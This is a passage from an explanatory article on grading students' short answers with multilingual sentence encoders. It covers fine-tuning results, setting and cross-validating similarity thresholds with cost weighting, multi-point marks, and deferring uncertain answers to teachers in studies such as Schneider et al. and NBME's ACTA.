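Both columns are for fine-tuned encoders. "Tuning" means trying different values for the margin, the number of frozen layers, the size of the final vector and the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights). Tuning added about one percentage point, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that it isn't essential. They used LaBSE for the rest of the study, including the tests in which a teacher marks the doubtful answers.

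After fine-tuning, LaBSE leads BERT by only 1.2 points. One likely reason is that most students answer in the language of the reference, so it hardly matters whether translations have similar vectors. Another is that fine-tuning on millions of pairs gives BERT much of the sentence-pair training it lacked. A school with only a few hundred marked answers can't count on fine-tuning to do this, so its choice of starting model probably matters more.

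The table doesn't show how much fine-tuning helped, because it has no row for an encoder that wasn't fine-tuned. Yoon's experiment is more informative on this point, though much smaller. Training raised accuracy by 16 points with the same references.

### How the choice of test answers affects the accuracy

About 58% of the Classtime answers were right, so Schneider and colleagues added random answers to other questions as wrong answers, to train on equal numbers of each. A random answer is almost certain to be wrong, but it is also very easy to reject. If a question asks for a form of "sit", an encoder can reject "photosynthesis" without capturing any grammar. The encoder also learns little from such answers, since their cosine soon falls below the margin and they stop contributing to the loss.

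If the test set was also balanced by adding random answers, the published accuracy of 86.5% is too high for real answers, meaning those that students wrote for the question. Out of every 100 real answers, 58 are right and 42 wrong, so balancing them takes 16 random ones, for a total of 116. An accuracy of 86.5% means that the grader marked about 100.3 of the 116 correctly. If those included all 16 random answers, it marked 84.3 of the 100 real ones correctly, an accuracy of about 84%.

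Schneider and colleagues don't state whether they balanced the test set. Their precision and recall figures imply that about 47% of the test answers were wrong. That is between the 42% in the original data and the 50% of a balanced set, so it doesn't show whether they balanced it. The true accuracy is probably between 84% and 86.5%, whereas marking every answer right would have scored between 50% and 58%.

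Removing duplicates may have lowered the measured accuracy, at least on questions where much of the class writes the same thing. If twenty students write "sitting", the test counts that answer once, although the grader would have marked all twenty correctly. Common answers are probably easier to grade than rare ones, and many of them match the reference exactly. But ordinary text matching could mark those too, so accuracy per distinct answer is a fairer measure of the encoder's contribution than accuracy per student.

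### Multilingual encoders in 2026

Newer models have replaced multilingual BERT. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) divides them into two families: multilingual encoders of the BERT type, such as XLM-RoBERTa, that are trained on text pairs, and large language models that were built to generate text and then adapted to produce embeddings.

Widely used models in the first family include multilingual E5, BGE-M3 and LaBSE, which is still in use six years after its release. The second family includes Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding, with up to 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini Embedding 2. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) also covers newer releases such as Microsoft's Harrier-OSS-270M. Grading research already uses some of these models. For example, *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer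 grading* (March 2026) uses the BGE-M3 similarity between a student's answer and the description of a full-credit answer, alongside simpler features such as answer length and shared words.

The basic method has changed less than the models. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google encoder that still averages the vectors of individual words and word pieces, and is still trained to give a true pair a higher similarity than the other pairs in the batch. One difference is the use of hard negatives, which are wrong matches that resemble the right one. In grading, these would be plausible wrong answers, and they should train an encoder better than the random answers in the Classtime data did.

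A higher score on a general benchmark doesn't necessarily mean better grading. Gemini Embedding 2 scored 69.9 on a broad multilingual benchmark, compared with 68.4 for its predecessor. Most of the difference came from tasks such as finding translations, where the score rose from 79.3 to 85.4. Both versions scored 79.4 on judging how similar two sentences are, the task closest to grading. Rankings also depend on how a benchmark combines its task scores into one number, as *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* points out.

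Size and privacy may matter more to a school than a point or two on a benchmark. Google released EmbeddingGemma 2 in October 2026, having trained it partly to reproduce the vectors of the larger Gemini Embedding 2. It uses 271 million parameters for text, which is small enough to run on a school's own computers, so the school doesn't have to send students' answers to an outside service. The model produces 768 numbers per text, and users can keep only the first 128 to save space.

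### Evidence on grading with newer encoders

For *ALICE*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) collected 16,572 answers from German school students to 112 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. They fine-tuned encoders on 90 of the questions to match each answer with a description of an incorrect, a partially correct or a correct answer. In the main experiments, the model received the answer and the description together. Another experiment encoded them separately, as a similarity grader does, but combined the vectors by multiplying them element by element instead of taking their cosine.

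On new answers to familiar questions, separate encoding did about as well as joint encoding. Its best F1, averaged with equal weight over the three levels, was 75.8 on a 100-point scale, compared with 76.7 for joint encoding. On the 22 questions the encoders hadn't seen, the best scores were 66.2 for separate encoding and 69.5 for joint encoding. Joint encoding was usually better on new questions, though not for every model. The best results came from encoders built on Llama 3.2, a family of small language models from 2024. With separate encoding, mmBERT, a newer multilingual BERT-type model, reached 70.4 on familiar questions and 60.2 on new ones.

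A school that fine-tunes on a few dozen of its own questions is in the same position as Sun and colleagues, and should expect the encoder to do noticeably worse on next year's exam than on this year's. Schneider and colleagues had less reason to expect such a drop. They trained on nearly a million questions, so a new one was likely to resemble something in the training data.

Results are weaker without fine-tuning. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* uses the similarity from an off-the-shelf English encoder, nomic-embed-text-v1, directly as the grade. On seven collections of student answers, its average error was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as giving every student the average grade. That comparison favors the constant grade because most students in these collections did well. When all parts of the grade range counted equally, the encoder's error was 0.29 and the constant grade's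 was 0.34. The encoder did best on the North Texas computer science answers, with an error of 0.20 against 0.35 for the constant grade, but it did worse than the constant grade on another collection. Some of the error probably comes from similarity scores bunching together rather than from bad comparisons, since a wrong answer with a similarity of 0.6 gets a grade of 0.6. Fitting a curve or a threshold to a few marked answers would remove that part of the error.

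Scientific notation is particularly difficult for embedding models. *Evaluating NLP Embedding Models for Handling Science-Specific Symbolic Expressions in Student Texts* (2025) tested whether encoders give a symbolic expression a higher similarity to a correct description than to an incorrect one. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best. When the descriptions named related concepts, it gave a randomly chosen correct pair a higher similarity than a randomly chosen incorrect pair about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would need further training to grade a physics or chemistry exam full of formulas.

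Results from the same OpenAI encoder depend heavily on what is added to the text. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarities with human ratings for 120 pairs of teachers' comments on essays. The encoder's correlation with the ratings was highest, at 0.67, when each comment followed a short description stating that the text was instructor feedback on a student's paragraph. The correlation between the two human raters was 0.76, while two older encoders, MiniLM and MPNet, stayed below 0.3. The study used comments rather than student answers, but prefixes are easy to add when grading answers too. Many current encoders expect a phrase that names the task, and a grader should use the same phrase for the reference and the student's answer.

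An older encoder can outperform a newer one. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 encoders on sentences in more than 275 languages. For each sentence, the encoder had to give a higher similarity to the faithful English version than to one with a single change of meaning, such as "the doctor doesn't believe the treatment works" in place of "the doctor believes the treatment works". Guessing would score 50%. LaBSE came second with 87.9% correct, while the newer and far larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B came sixth with 80.1%.

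This test suits LaBSE, which was trained to match sentences with their translations. The test also covers many languages for which the other encoders had little training text. Qwen3 might well do better than LaBSE when a class answers in German to a German reference. Still, the encoder must detect one altered detail in an otherwise identical sentence, as a grader must when a student gets one word wrong. Scores also fell as texts got longer, by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs in one collection, although the change still affected only one sentence.

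Because the evidence is mixed, it makes sense to try two or three encoders, including LaBSE, on a few hundred answers that teachers have already marked. Encoding that many answers takes minutes on an ordinary computer, and the comparison uses the school's own subjects and languages. The best choice is the encoder that most often ranks right answers above wrong ones, however high or low its similarity scores are overall.

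## Setting the similarity threshold

A good encoder ranks right answers above wrong ones, but the ranking doesn't show how high a similarity score must be for an answer to count as right. To set this threshold, a teacher marks a sample of answers, and the software finds the one that best matches the teacher's marks.

### Choosing a threshold from marked answers

Suppose a teacher has marked ten answers to one question, R for right and W for wrong. Next to each mark is the answer's similarity to the reference:

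| Similarity | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's mark | R | R | R | W | R | R | W | R | W | W |

No threshold can reproduce all ten marks, because the wrong answer at 0.86 is more similar to the reference than three of the right answers are. The software doesn't have to try every possible number, either. Moving the threshold from 0.73 to 0.76 changes nobody's mark, since no answer lies between them, so ten answers allow only eleven different outcomes. Three of them are worth comparing:

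| Threshold | False passes | False fails | Marks that match the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.87 | 0 | 3 | 7 of 10 |

The first two tie, and none of the other outcomes does better. It makes more sense to choose between them by considering which of the two errors is worse. Sheng and Ling (2006), in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, suggest breaking such ties by choosing the threshold in the wider "valley", the range in which errors stay low, because small changes in the scores then matter less. Here that favors a threshold between 0.58 and 0.66 over one between 0.72 and 0.77, but with ten answers the width of a gap is mostly luck.

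### Weighing false passes against false fails

A school that considers a false fail twice as bad as a false pass can count 2 for each false fail and 1 for each false pass. The total is then 2 at a threshold of 0.65, 3 at 0.75 and 6 at 0.87, so 0.65 is best. If the school instead considers a false pass three times as bad as a false fail, the totals are 6, 4 and 3, and 0.87 is best. The threshold of 0.75 is best only when a false pass is between one and two times as bad as a false fail.

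Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, P the cost of a false pass and F the cost of a false fail. Passing the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × P, and failing it has an expected cost of p × F. Passing is at least as good when (1 − p) × P ≤ p × F, which simplifies to

p ≥ P / (P + F)

If failing a right answer is as bad as passing a wrong one, the software should pass answers that are at least 50% likely to be right. If failing a right answer is twice as bad, the minimum drops to about 33%, so an answer with a 40% chance of being right passes even though it is probably wrong. If passing a wrong answer is three times as bad, the minimum rises to 75%.

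The rule needs a probability, and a similarity isn't one. One solution is to fit an S-shaped curve to the marked answers, which converts each similarity s into an estimated probability of being right:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Suppose the best fit has a = 20 and b = −15. An answer with a similarity of 0.75 then has a 50% chance of being right. The minimum probability of 1/3 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.72, and 3/4 to about 0.80.

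The other solution is to skip probabilities and search for the threshold with the lowest total cost, as in the ten-answer example. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) notes that this requires only a correct ranking. In Sheng and Ling's experiments, searching clearly beat the formula on nine of twelve datasets from fields such as medical diagnosis and credit. The probabilities came from decision trees, which often estimate them badly, so a well-fitted curve might have narrowed the gap.

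Neither method can determine how serious each kind of error is. In an exam, a false fail usually seems worse than a false pass. Schneider and colleagues point out that a grading error can make a student fail a course or even repeat a school year. However, only students who fail unfairly have a reason to complain, so a school with an easy appeals process will correct many false fails but almost no false passes.

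For practice exercises, there is evidence that false passes do more harm than false fails. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* surveyed and interviewed students who had used an AI grader for short explanations of computer code, and estimated how each kind of error affected their learning. According to Orgill's (2026) summary, false passes harmed learning because students were less likely to suspect a mistake when the grader had marked their answer correct. False fails harmed only some students, probably the less engaged ones. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier research for nearly the opposite view, that students learn more when the mistakes a program points out are real, even if it misses others. The study of code explanations seems more relevant because its errors came from a short-answer grader.

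If a school doesn't choose how much false passes and false fails should count, its software's default may set this. The threshold-tuning tool in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, maximises balanced accuracy unless the user picks another measure, according to the library's guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that pass and the share of wrong answers that fail. With six right and four wrong answers, each false fail lowers the first share by 1/6 and each false pass lowers the second by 1/4, so a false pass counts 1.5 times as much as a false fail. The tool would select the threshold of 0.75. In a class where 90% of answers are right, a false pass would count nine times as much as a false fail. A teacher who worries mainly about false fails would get the wrong threshold without noticing.

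### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

Tuning alone raised Schneider and colleagues' best threshold from 0.608 to 0.753 for LaBSE and from 0.636 to 0.754 for multilingual BERT. One possible reason is a higher margin. The margin is the similarity towards which training pushes wrong answers, and it was one of the settings they tuned. It was 0.2 before tuning, and the midpoint between 0.2 and 1 is 0.6, close to both earlier thresholds. A margin of 0.5 would move the midpoint to 0.75, which would explain most of the shift.

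Off-the-shelf encoders differ even more. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, had six of them score 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had also rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. But the share of pairs that passed a threshold of 0.8 was 17.5% with all-mpnet-base-v2, 82.6% with e5-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs that highly. The e5-base-v2 encoder was trained with a temperature of 0.01, which is low enough to encourage similarity scores to cluster at high values.

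Tacheny shows that most of this difference is a matter of scale. For each encoder, he fitted an increasing curve that converts the cosine into the average human rating. The curve never reverses the order of two pairs, so it neither improves nor worsens the ranking. With raw cosines, 29% to 73% of the pairs scoring above 0.8 had human ratings of at least 0.8, depending on the encoder. With converted scores, the range was 79% to 86%.

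However, the converted scores were too low on two other collections of sentence pairs, where the raters had followed different instructions. On one of these collections, conversion increased the average gap between all-mpnet-base-v2's scores and the ratings from 0.04 with raw cosines to 0.11. A curve for grading also has to be based on teachers' marks rather than similarity ratings, because a teacher may fail an answer that most people would call very similar to the reference.

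The best threshold also depends on the students. Suppose that 60% of one class's answers are right, and that an answer exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of being right. The next class finds the topic harder, and only 30% of its answers are right. If right answers look as they did before, and wrong answers do too, the odds at the threshold fall from 1 to

1 × (0.3/0.7) / (0.6/0.4) = 0.29

which is a probability of 22%. The same threshold now passes answers that are probably wrong, and the teacher should raise it. Elkan proves the general formula for this adjustment. In practice the wrong answers of a weaker class may also be different, and then no formula can replace a new sample of marked answers.

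Adding reference answers can only turn fails into passes, so a threshold that suits one reference may be too lenient with five. The best threshold can also differ between questions in the same exam, even with the same encoder and students.

### Testing the threshold on other answers

The threshold of 0.75 matched the teacher on eight of the ten answers, but its accuracy on new answers may be lower than 80%. The software picked it from eleven possible thresholds because it did well on those ten answers, which was partly luck.

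Cross-validation gives a more realistic estimate. For each of the ten answers in turn, the software sets that answer aside, chooses the best threshold for the other nine, and uses it to mark the one set aside. Suppose it always picks the middle of the best gap, or of the widest gap if several tie. Without the right answer at 0.66, the best threshold is 0.745, and that answer fails. Without the wrong answer at 0.72, the best threshold is 0.62, and that answer passes. The wrong answers at 0.86 and 0.58 also pass when they are set aside. Only six of the ten marks match the teacher's, down from eight.

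Medical researchers have measured the same effect on real data. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) combined 100 studies in which 44,503 people had filled in a depression questionnaire and had a diagnostic interview. The questionnaire is scored from 0 to 27, and the best cutoff for the whole group was 8. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and found the best cutoff for each. It ranged from 2 to 21, and was 8 in only 17% of the samples. On average, these cutoffs appeared to detect 6.4 percentage points more of the people with depression than a cutoff of 8 did in the whole group. With samples of 1,000 people, the range narrowed to 5 to 11, and the overestimate fell to 1.8 points. When the researchers used a cutoff of 8 in every sample, the average overestimate disappeared.

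Only about ten people in a typical sample of 100 had depression, so a few of them could move the cutoff a long way. A hundred student answers usually include more than ten wrong ones, so the threshold should be more stable. But a class of thirty may well give only ten wrong answers, and then a few of them could also move the threshold a long way.

The answers used to fine-tune an encoder can't also be used to choose the threshold. Training has already moved the scores of right and wrong answers far apart, so almost any threshold between them seems to work, but the scores of new answers are more spread out. scikit-learn's guide also warns against this kind of reuse. A school that fine-tunes therefore needs three separate sets of marked answers: one to train the encoder, one to choose the threshold and one to test it. With an off-the-shelf encoder, it needs only the last two.

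If the school will apply the threshold to more answers to the same questions, the teacher can divide the existing answers at random into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. If the school will apply it to next year's questions, the test set should contain only questions that weren't used to choose the threshold. Otherwise the test measures only how well the threshold works on the questions used to choose it.

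### Marks with several points

Many questions are worth more than one mark, and the simplest way to grade them is to add thresholds, for example 0 marks below 0.60, 1 mark from 0.60 to 0.80 and 2 marks above that. A scale from 0 to 5 needs five thresholds, and setting each one requires enough marked answers near it, which is difficult when few students get 1 or 2. Schneider and colleagues, who graded answers only as right or wrong, expect a similar system to be off by a point or more quite often on such scales. They think a teacher would still have to check the marks in a real exam, which removes much of the benefit of automatic grading.

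The usual test for this kind of grading is the North Texas data, often called the Mohler dataset. Mohler, Bunescu and Mihalcea (*Learning to Grade Short Answer Questions using Semantic Similarity Measures*, 2011) collected its 2,273 answers from 31 students in a university data structures course. The 80 questions came from ten assignments and two exams. For a question on the main advantages of object-oriented programming, the whole reference answer is "Abstraction and reusability". A student who listed reusable components, extensibility and maintainability, among other things, got 4 out of 5.

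Two graduate students marked every answer from 0 to 5, with no instructions beyond the scale. Researchers treat the average of their marks as the correct one. The two gave the same mark 57.7% of the time and were one point apart another 22.9% of the time. One was more generous, with an average mark of 4.43 compared with the other's 3.94.

Mohler and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.659 for the human markers, which is easy to misread as the difference between the two markers. Their breakdown of the disagreements gives an RMSE of 1.32 between the markers. The published figure is half that, apparently because it compares each marker with the average of the two. A third person who differed from both markers as much as they differ from each other would have an RMSE of 1.14 against that average. Giving every answer the dataset's mean mark would result in an RMSE of 1.10. A program can therefore get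 a low RMSE on this dataset just by giving marks close to the mean, so a low RMSE doesn't show that it marks better than a person.

Desmarais and colleagues compared each answer in this dataset with its reference using four off-the-shelf encoders. The correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.48 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model from 2021, to 0.54 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They considered this too weak for a single curve covering all the questions, particularly at low similarities. The relationship also varied a lot between questions. On some it was weak, and on others nearly everyone had full marks. They therefore fit a separate curve for each question.

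A teacher first marks 15 answers to the question, chosen to cover the range of similarities. To mark a new answer with similarity s, the software averages those 15 marks and gives more weight to answers with a similar score. If a marked answer has similarity sᵢ and mark hᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = e^(−(s − sᵢ)² / (2σ²))

and the new answer's mark is

f(s) = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The published weight also includes a constant factor, which cancels in the division. The number σ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. A value of 0.046 gave the lowest error.

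A small example has three marked answers instead of 15, with similarities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 and marks of 5, 4 and 2. A new answer has a similarity of 0.85. The two nearest marked answers are each 0.05 away and have a weight of 0.55. The third is 0.15 away and has a weight of 0.005. The new answer's mark is (0.55×5 + 0.55×4 + 0.005×2) / (0.55 + 0.55 + 0.005), or about 4.5. With a much larger σ of 0.5, all three weights would be nearly equal, and the mark would be 3.7, close to the plain average. With a very small σ, only the nearest marked answers would count, so a new answer at 0.86 would get a 5, the mark of the answer at 0.90.

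This curve can slope downwards. If the teacher gave 5 to an answer at 0.75 and 3 to one at 0.90, and marked nothing in between, a new answer at 0.90 would get fewer points than one at 0.75, which would be hard to explain to a student. Mohler and colleagues avoided this problem in 2011 with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the score rises. In this example it would give both answers a 4. With only 15 marked answers, some reversals will be due to chance, so preventing them seems sensible.

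With 15 teacher-marked answers per question, Desmarais and colleagues' method reached an RMSE of 0.717 using OpenAI's encoder, slightly lower than the 0.732 of an earlier system that fine-tuned BERT. With 23, the error fell to about 0.60. However, each question has only about 30 answers, so the teacher has to mark half of them to reach 15, and marking 23 leaves only about seven for the computer. Desmarais and colleagues argue that the error depends on how many answers the teacher marks, not on how many remain, so 15 should also be enough for a class of more than 100. This is plausible and would save 85% of the marking, but the dataset is too small to test it.

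Most of the marks are also near the top of the scale, which makes the results hard to judge. Desmarais and colleagues give an example in which five students have marks of 5, 4.5, 5, 5 and 5, and the program predicts 4.91, 4.92, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.9. The correlation is −0.88 although every prediction is close, so they conclude that RMSE is the better measure. But the example also shows a weakness of RMSE, which is only 0.21 even though the program gave its highest mark to the only student who had made a mistake.

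The published results lack a comparison with a program that ignores similarity and gives every answer the average mark of the 15 marked answers. The reported RMSE of 0.717 and correlation of 0.55 allow a rough estimate of how such a program would perform. If both figures describe the same pool of answers, giving every answer the pool's average mark would have produced an RMSE of at most 0.86. The curves would then have reduced the RMSE by at most 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

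A better curve can't help much if similarity is only weakly related to marks. In Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer's study of handwritten physics solutions, the correlation between the similarity of two solutions and the closeness of their marks never rose above 0.25. They consider that enough for sorting solutions into groups, but not for grading without supervision. Desmarais and colleagues also leave final responsibility with the teacher, and they plan next to find out which automatic marks need checking.

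## Passing uncertain answers to a teacher

Software with a single threshold has to mark every answer, even when the similarity is so close to the threshold that the mark is little better than a guess. Schneider and colleagues use two thresholds, so their software passes answers above the upper one, fails those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a teacher.

With thresholds of 0.60 and 0.87, the ten answers from the previous section divide like this:

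| Similarity | Teacher's marks | Who marks them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.91, 0.88 | R, R, R | The software passes all three |
| 0.86, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66 | W, R, R, W, R | The teacher |
| 0.58, 0.41 | W, W | The software fails both |

All five automatic marks agree with the teacher's. A single threshold of 0.75 gave wrong marks to the answers with similarities of 0.86 and 0.66, and the teacher now marks both.

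But these thresholds were chosen using the same ten answers that they mark, and cross-validation gives a much worse result. In each round, the software sets one answer aside and picks the thresholds that defer as few of the other nine as possible without an error, placing each threshold midway between the scores on either side of it. When the wrong answer at 0.86 is set aside, the upper threshold drops to 0.745, so that answer passes. When the right answer at 0.66 is set aside, the lower threshold rises to 0.745, so that answer fails. Over the ten rounds, the software still marks five answers and defers five, but two of its five marks are wrong.

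### Turning tolerated errors into thresholds

Few teachers could say which similarity thresholds they want, so Schneider and colleagues let them specify how many errors they would accept. The teacher sets a minimum accuracy for automatic passes, which is the share of the software's passes that deserve to pass, and another for automatic fails, which is the share of its fails that deserve to fail. The software tries every possible threshold on a set of marked answers. It keeps the lowest upper threshold and the highest lower threshold that meet the two minimums, because these leave the least work for the teacher.

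For the ten answers, the upper threshold could be any of these:

| Upper threshold | Answers passed | Right answers among them | Accuracy of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 0.84 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.79 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.69 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 0.62 | 8 | 6 | 75% |

A teacher who accepts no false passes gets an upper threshold of 0.87, while one who sets a minimum of 80% for passes gets 0.75. With the same minimum for fails, the lower threshold stays at 0.60, so only the answers at 0.72 and 0.66 go to the teacher. If the teacher lowers both minimums to 75%, the upper threshold falls to 0.62 and the lower one rises to 0.75, so they cross and no answers are deferred. Schneider and colleagues then raise the upper threshold to meet the lower one, which brings back a single threshold.

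As the threshold drops, accuracy is too low at 0.84 but acceptable again at 0.79, so a search that stopped at the first failure would leave the teacher three extra answers to grade. Schneider and colleagues suggest binary search to save time, but that method assumes accuracy falls steadily and could miss the best threshold in a small sample. Trying every value is safer and takes no noticeable time for one class.

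The formula printed in their paper divides the number of correct passes by the size of the whole dataset, not by the number of passes. In the example, a threshold of 0.87 would then have an accuracy of 3/10, although all three passes are correct. They can't have used the formula as printed, because their software met the 90% minimum accuracy while passing 49% of the answers, and the formula could then give at most 49%.

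They also call the tolerated error a "false positive rate", which usually means the share of wrong answers that pass. The two can differ a lot. At a threshold of 0.75, one of the six passed answers is wrong, which is an error of 17%, but there are four wrong answers in total, so the false positive rate in the usual sense is 25%. Teachers should know which of the two they are setting in the software.

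A threshold that meets the minimum on one set of answers may not meet it on another. Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Cost and Quality*, tested this with a BERT classifier on ASAP-SAS and on exam questions from a Japanese education company. They chose thresholds on one set of marked answers to keep the error below a given limit, then marked new answers to the same questions. The error stayed close to the limit in most settings, though new questions would be a harder test.

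Conformal prediction, which *Beyond the Score* (2025) applies to essays, gives each answer a set of possible marks, with a statistical guarantee that the set contains the true mark at least, say, 90% of the time. The software scores each possible mark by how badly it fits the answer, for example as 1 minus its estimated probability. It then uses a separate batch of marked answers to find a cutoff, chosen so that at most 10% of the true marks have scores above it. If the cutoff is 0.60, the set includes every mark with an estimated probability of at least 0.40. An answer with an estimated 70% chance of being right gets the set "right", and one with a 55% chance gets "right or wrong", so the software could pass it to a teacher.

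However, the guarantee covers all answers together. If half of 100 answers get a single mark, all ten permitted errors could fall among those 50, and the automatic marks would be only 80% accurate. The guarantee also depends on new answers resembling the ones used to set the cutoff.

### How much work deferral saved on the Classtime data

Schneider and colleagues required 90% accuracy for passes and 95% for fails. As a result, the software deferred answers that scored from 0.50 to 0.89 to a teacher. It passed 49% of the test answers, failed 13% and deferred 38%. About 92% of the automatic marks matched the teacher's, compared with 86.5% when the software marked everything.

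With a single threshold, the software makes 13.5 errors per 100 answers. When it defers 38 answers to a teacher, it marks the remaining 62 and gets about 5 wrong, so the other 8.5 errors must have been among the 38. A teacher who marks all 38 perfectly removes nearly two thirds of the errors, although the single threshold would have marked about 29 of those answers correctly.

Most of the deferred answers are wrong. The study's precision and recall imply that 47% of the test answers were wrong. If so, the software passed about 83% of the right answers but failed only about 26% of the wrong ones, which leaves the teacher 38 answers, roughly 30 of them wrong. The deferred answers are probably the more useful ones to read, since they show what the class misunderstood.

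The software saves teachers little marking under exam conditions. Schneider and colleagues cite human error rates of 0.5% to 6% for repetitive tasks and assume that a teaching assistant marks 98% of answers correctly. They required the same accuracy for the software's passes and did not let it fail any answers, so it could not fail anyone unjustly. Under these rules, it marked only about 10% of the answers, or three per question in a class of 30.

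They also suggest using the software as a second marker. A teacher marks everything, then rechecks the 38% of answers that the software would defer and any others where its mark differs from the teacher's. If the marks differ on about 10% of the other 62%, the teacher rechecks 44% in total. This saves more than half of a second round of marking but none of the first, so it only helps a school that would otherwise mark everything twice.

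### Deferral in medical exams

Deferral worked much better for the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) in the United States. In *ACTA*, Suen, Yaneva and colleagues (2023) tested a similarity grader on two sets of NBME questions. In the first set, 177 medical students each answered 44 questions. The second set had 71 questions, with an average of 176 answers each. A typical right answer is a diagnosis such as "plantar fasciitis".

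ACTA compares each new answer with answers to the same question that experts have already marked right or wrong. If the most similar one has a similarity of at least 0.95, the new answer gets the same mark. Otherwise a human marks it. This scheme needs only one threshold, because a low similarity suggests only that the answer is unlike anything the experts have marked, not that it is wrong.

Suen and colleagues fine-tuned a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, on pairs of answers to the same question. The distance d between two answers is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and the loss is

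- d² if the two answers have the same mark
- max(0, 0.5 − d)² if they have different marks

Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have a distance of 0.2. Their loss is 0.04 if they have the same mark and 0.09 if they don't. Training reduces this loss by moving their vectors together in the first case and apart in the second. Two wrong answers count as a matching pair even when they name unrelated diseases. This makes the vectors represent meaning less accurately, but it suits the task because both answers deserve the same mark.

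The test used the last 20% of answers to arrive, about 1,540 in the first set and 2,500 in the second:

| Question set | Encoder | Marked answers per question | F1 of automatic marks | Left for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fine-tuned | 20 | 0.995 | 35% |
| First | Fine-tuned | 142 | 0.982 | 3% |
| First | Off-the-shelf | 142 | 1.000 | 24% |
| Second | Fine-tuned | about 35 | 0.991 | 29% |
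| Second | Fine-tuned | about 141 | 0.972 | 7% |
| Second | Off-the-shelf | about 141 | 0.997 | 27% |

Giving every answer a passing grade would yield an F1 of 0.79. F1 falls slightly as the software marks more answers, probably because the additional ones are harder answers that it would otherwise leave to a teacher. The off-the-shelf encoder was even more accurate on the answers it marked, but it left far more for teachers to mark.

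Suen and colleagues also tried lower thresholds. At 0.65, the software deferred at most one answer in either set, and F1 never fell below 0.93. The method evidently works well enough on these questions that deferring answers to a teacher is almost optional.

The percentages in the table exclude the answers that experts marked beforehand. Experts marked 142 answers to each of 44 questions, or 6,248 in total, so that the software could mark about 1,500. The method saves work when many more students answer the same questions. NBME's *AI in Assessment Executive Summary* (2024) gives the example of 1,000 examinees and 20 questions, or 20,000 answers. If ACTA performed as it did on the first set, experts would mark 142 answers per question and about 25 of the remaining 858, which would save 83% of the work.

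NBME uses more than similarity to decide what a human should see. Suen and colleagues intend experts to review every examinee near or below the passing standard, however confident the software is. A school could do the same with little extra work for students within a few points of failing. Rezayi, Ha and colleagues (2025) have since adapted ACTA to practice exercises in which future doctors talk to simulated patients, where it achieved a mean F1 of 0.94 over eight scenarios.

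### Deferral with only a few reference answers

Bexte, Horbach and colleagues (2024), in *Scoring with Confidence?*, tested whether the same idea works for a teacher who writes new questions for each exam. They gave the software only five marked answers for each possible mark. Each new answer took the mark of the nearest one, and a human would mark it if the similarity was too low. They set a target for each dataset, usually about 0.10 above the weighted F1 of fully automatic marking, and looked for the lowest threshold that reached it on each question. These are the results without deferral for their fine-tuned encoder, and the targets:

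| Dataset | Average answer length (characters) | Weighted F1 without deferral | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| German university statistics exam | 18 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| US citizenship questions | 25 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Electricity and electronics (Beetle) | 49 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| School science (SciEntsBank) | 64 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| ASAP-SAS | 239 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Some questions met the target without any deferral. For many others, the software had to defer over half the answers, and the threshold that worked varied widely from one question to the next. Thresholds were similar for all questions only on the citizenship test, and only when the software counted differing letters instead of using embeddings. When Bexte and colleagues tried the same threshold for every question, average F1 barely changed over a wide range of thresholds and rose only once humans had to mark many of the answers.

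The results would probably be worse in practice. Bexte and colleagues found each threshold using the marks of the same answers it was meant to sort, and a teacher with a new question doesn't have those marks. Marking enough answers to find the threshold would take up much of the time the software is supposed to save.

Bexte and colleagues attribute the difference from ACTA to their using fewer references and having some harder questions. ACTA's results support the first reason. With the threshold fixed at 0.95, the share of answers left for humans fell from 35% to 3% as the number of references per question rose from 20 to 142. Bexte and colleagues had ten references for a right-or-wrong question.

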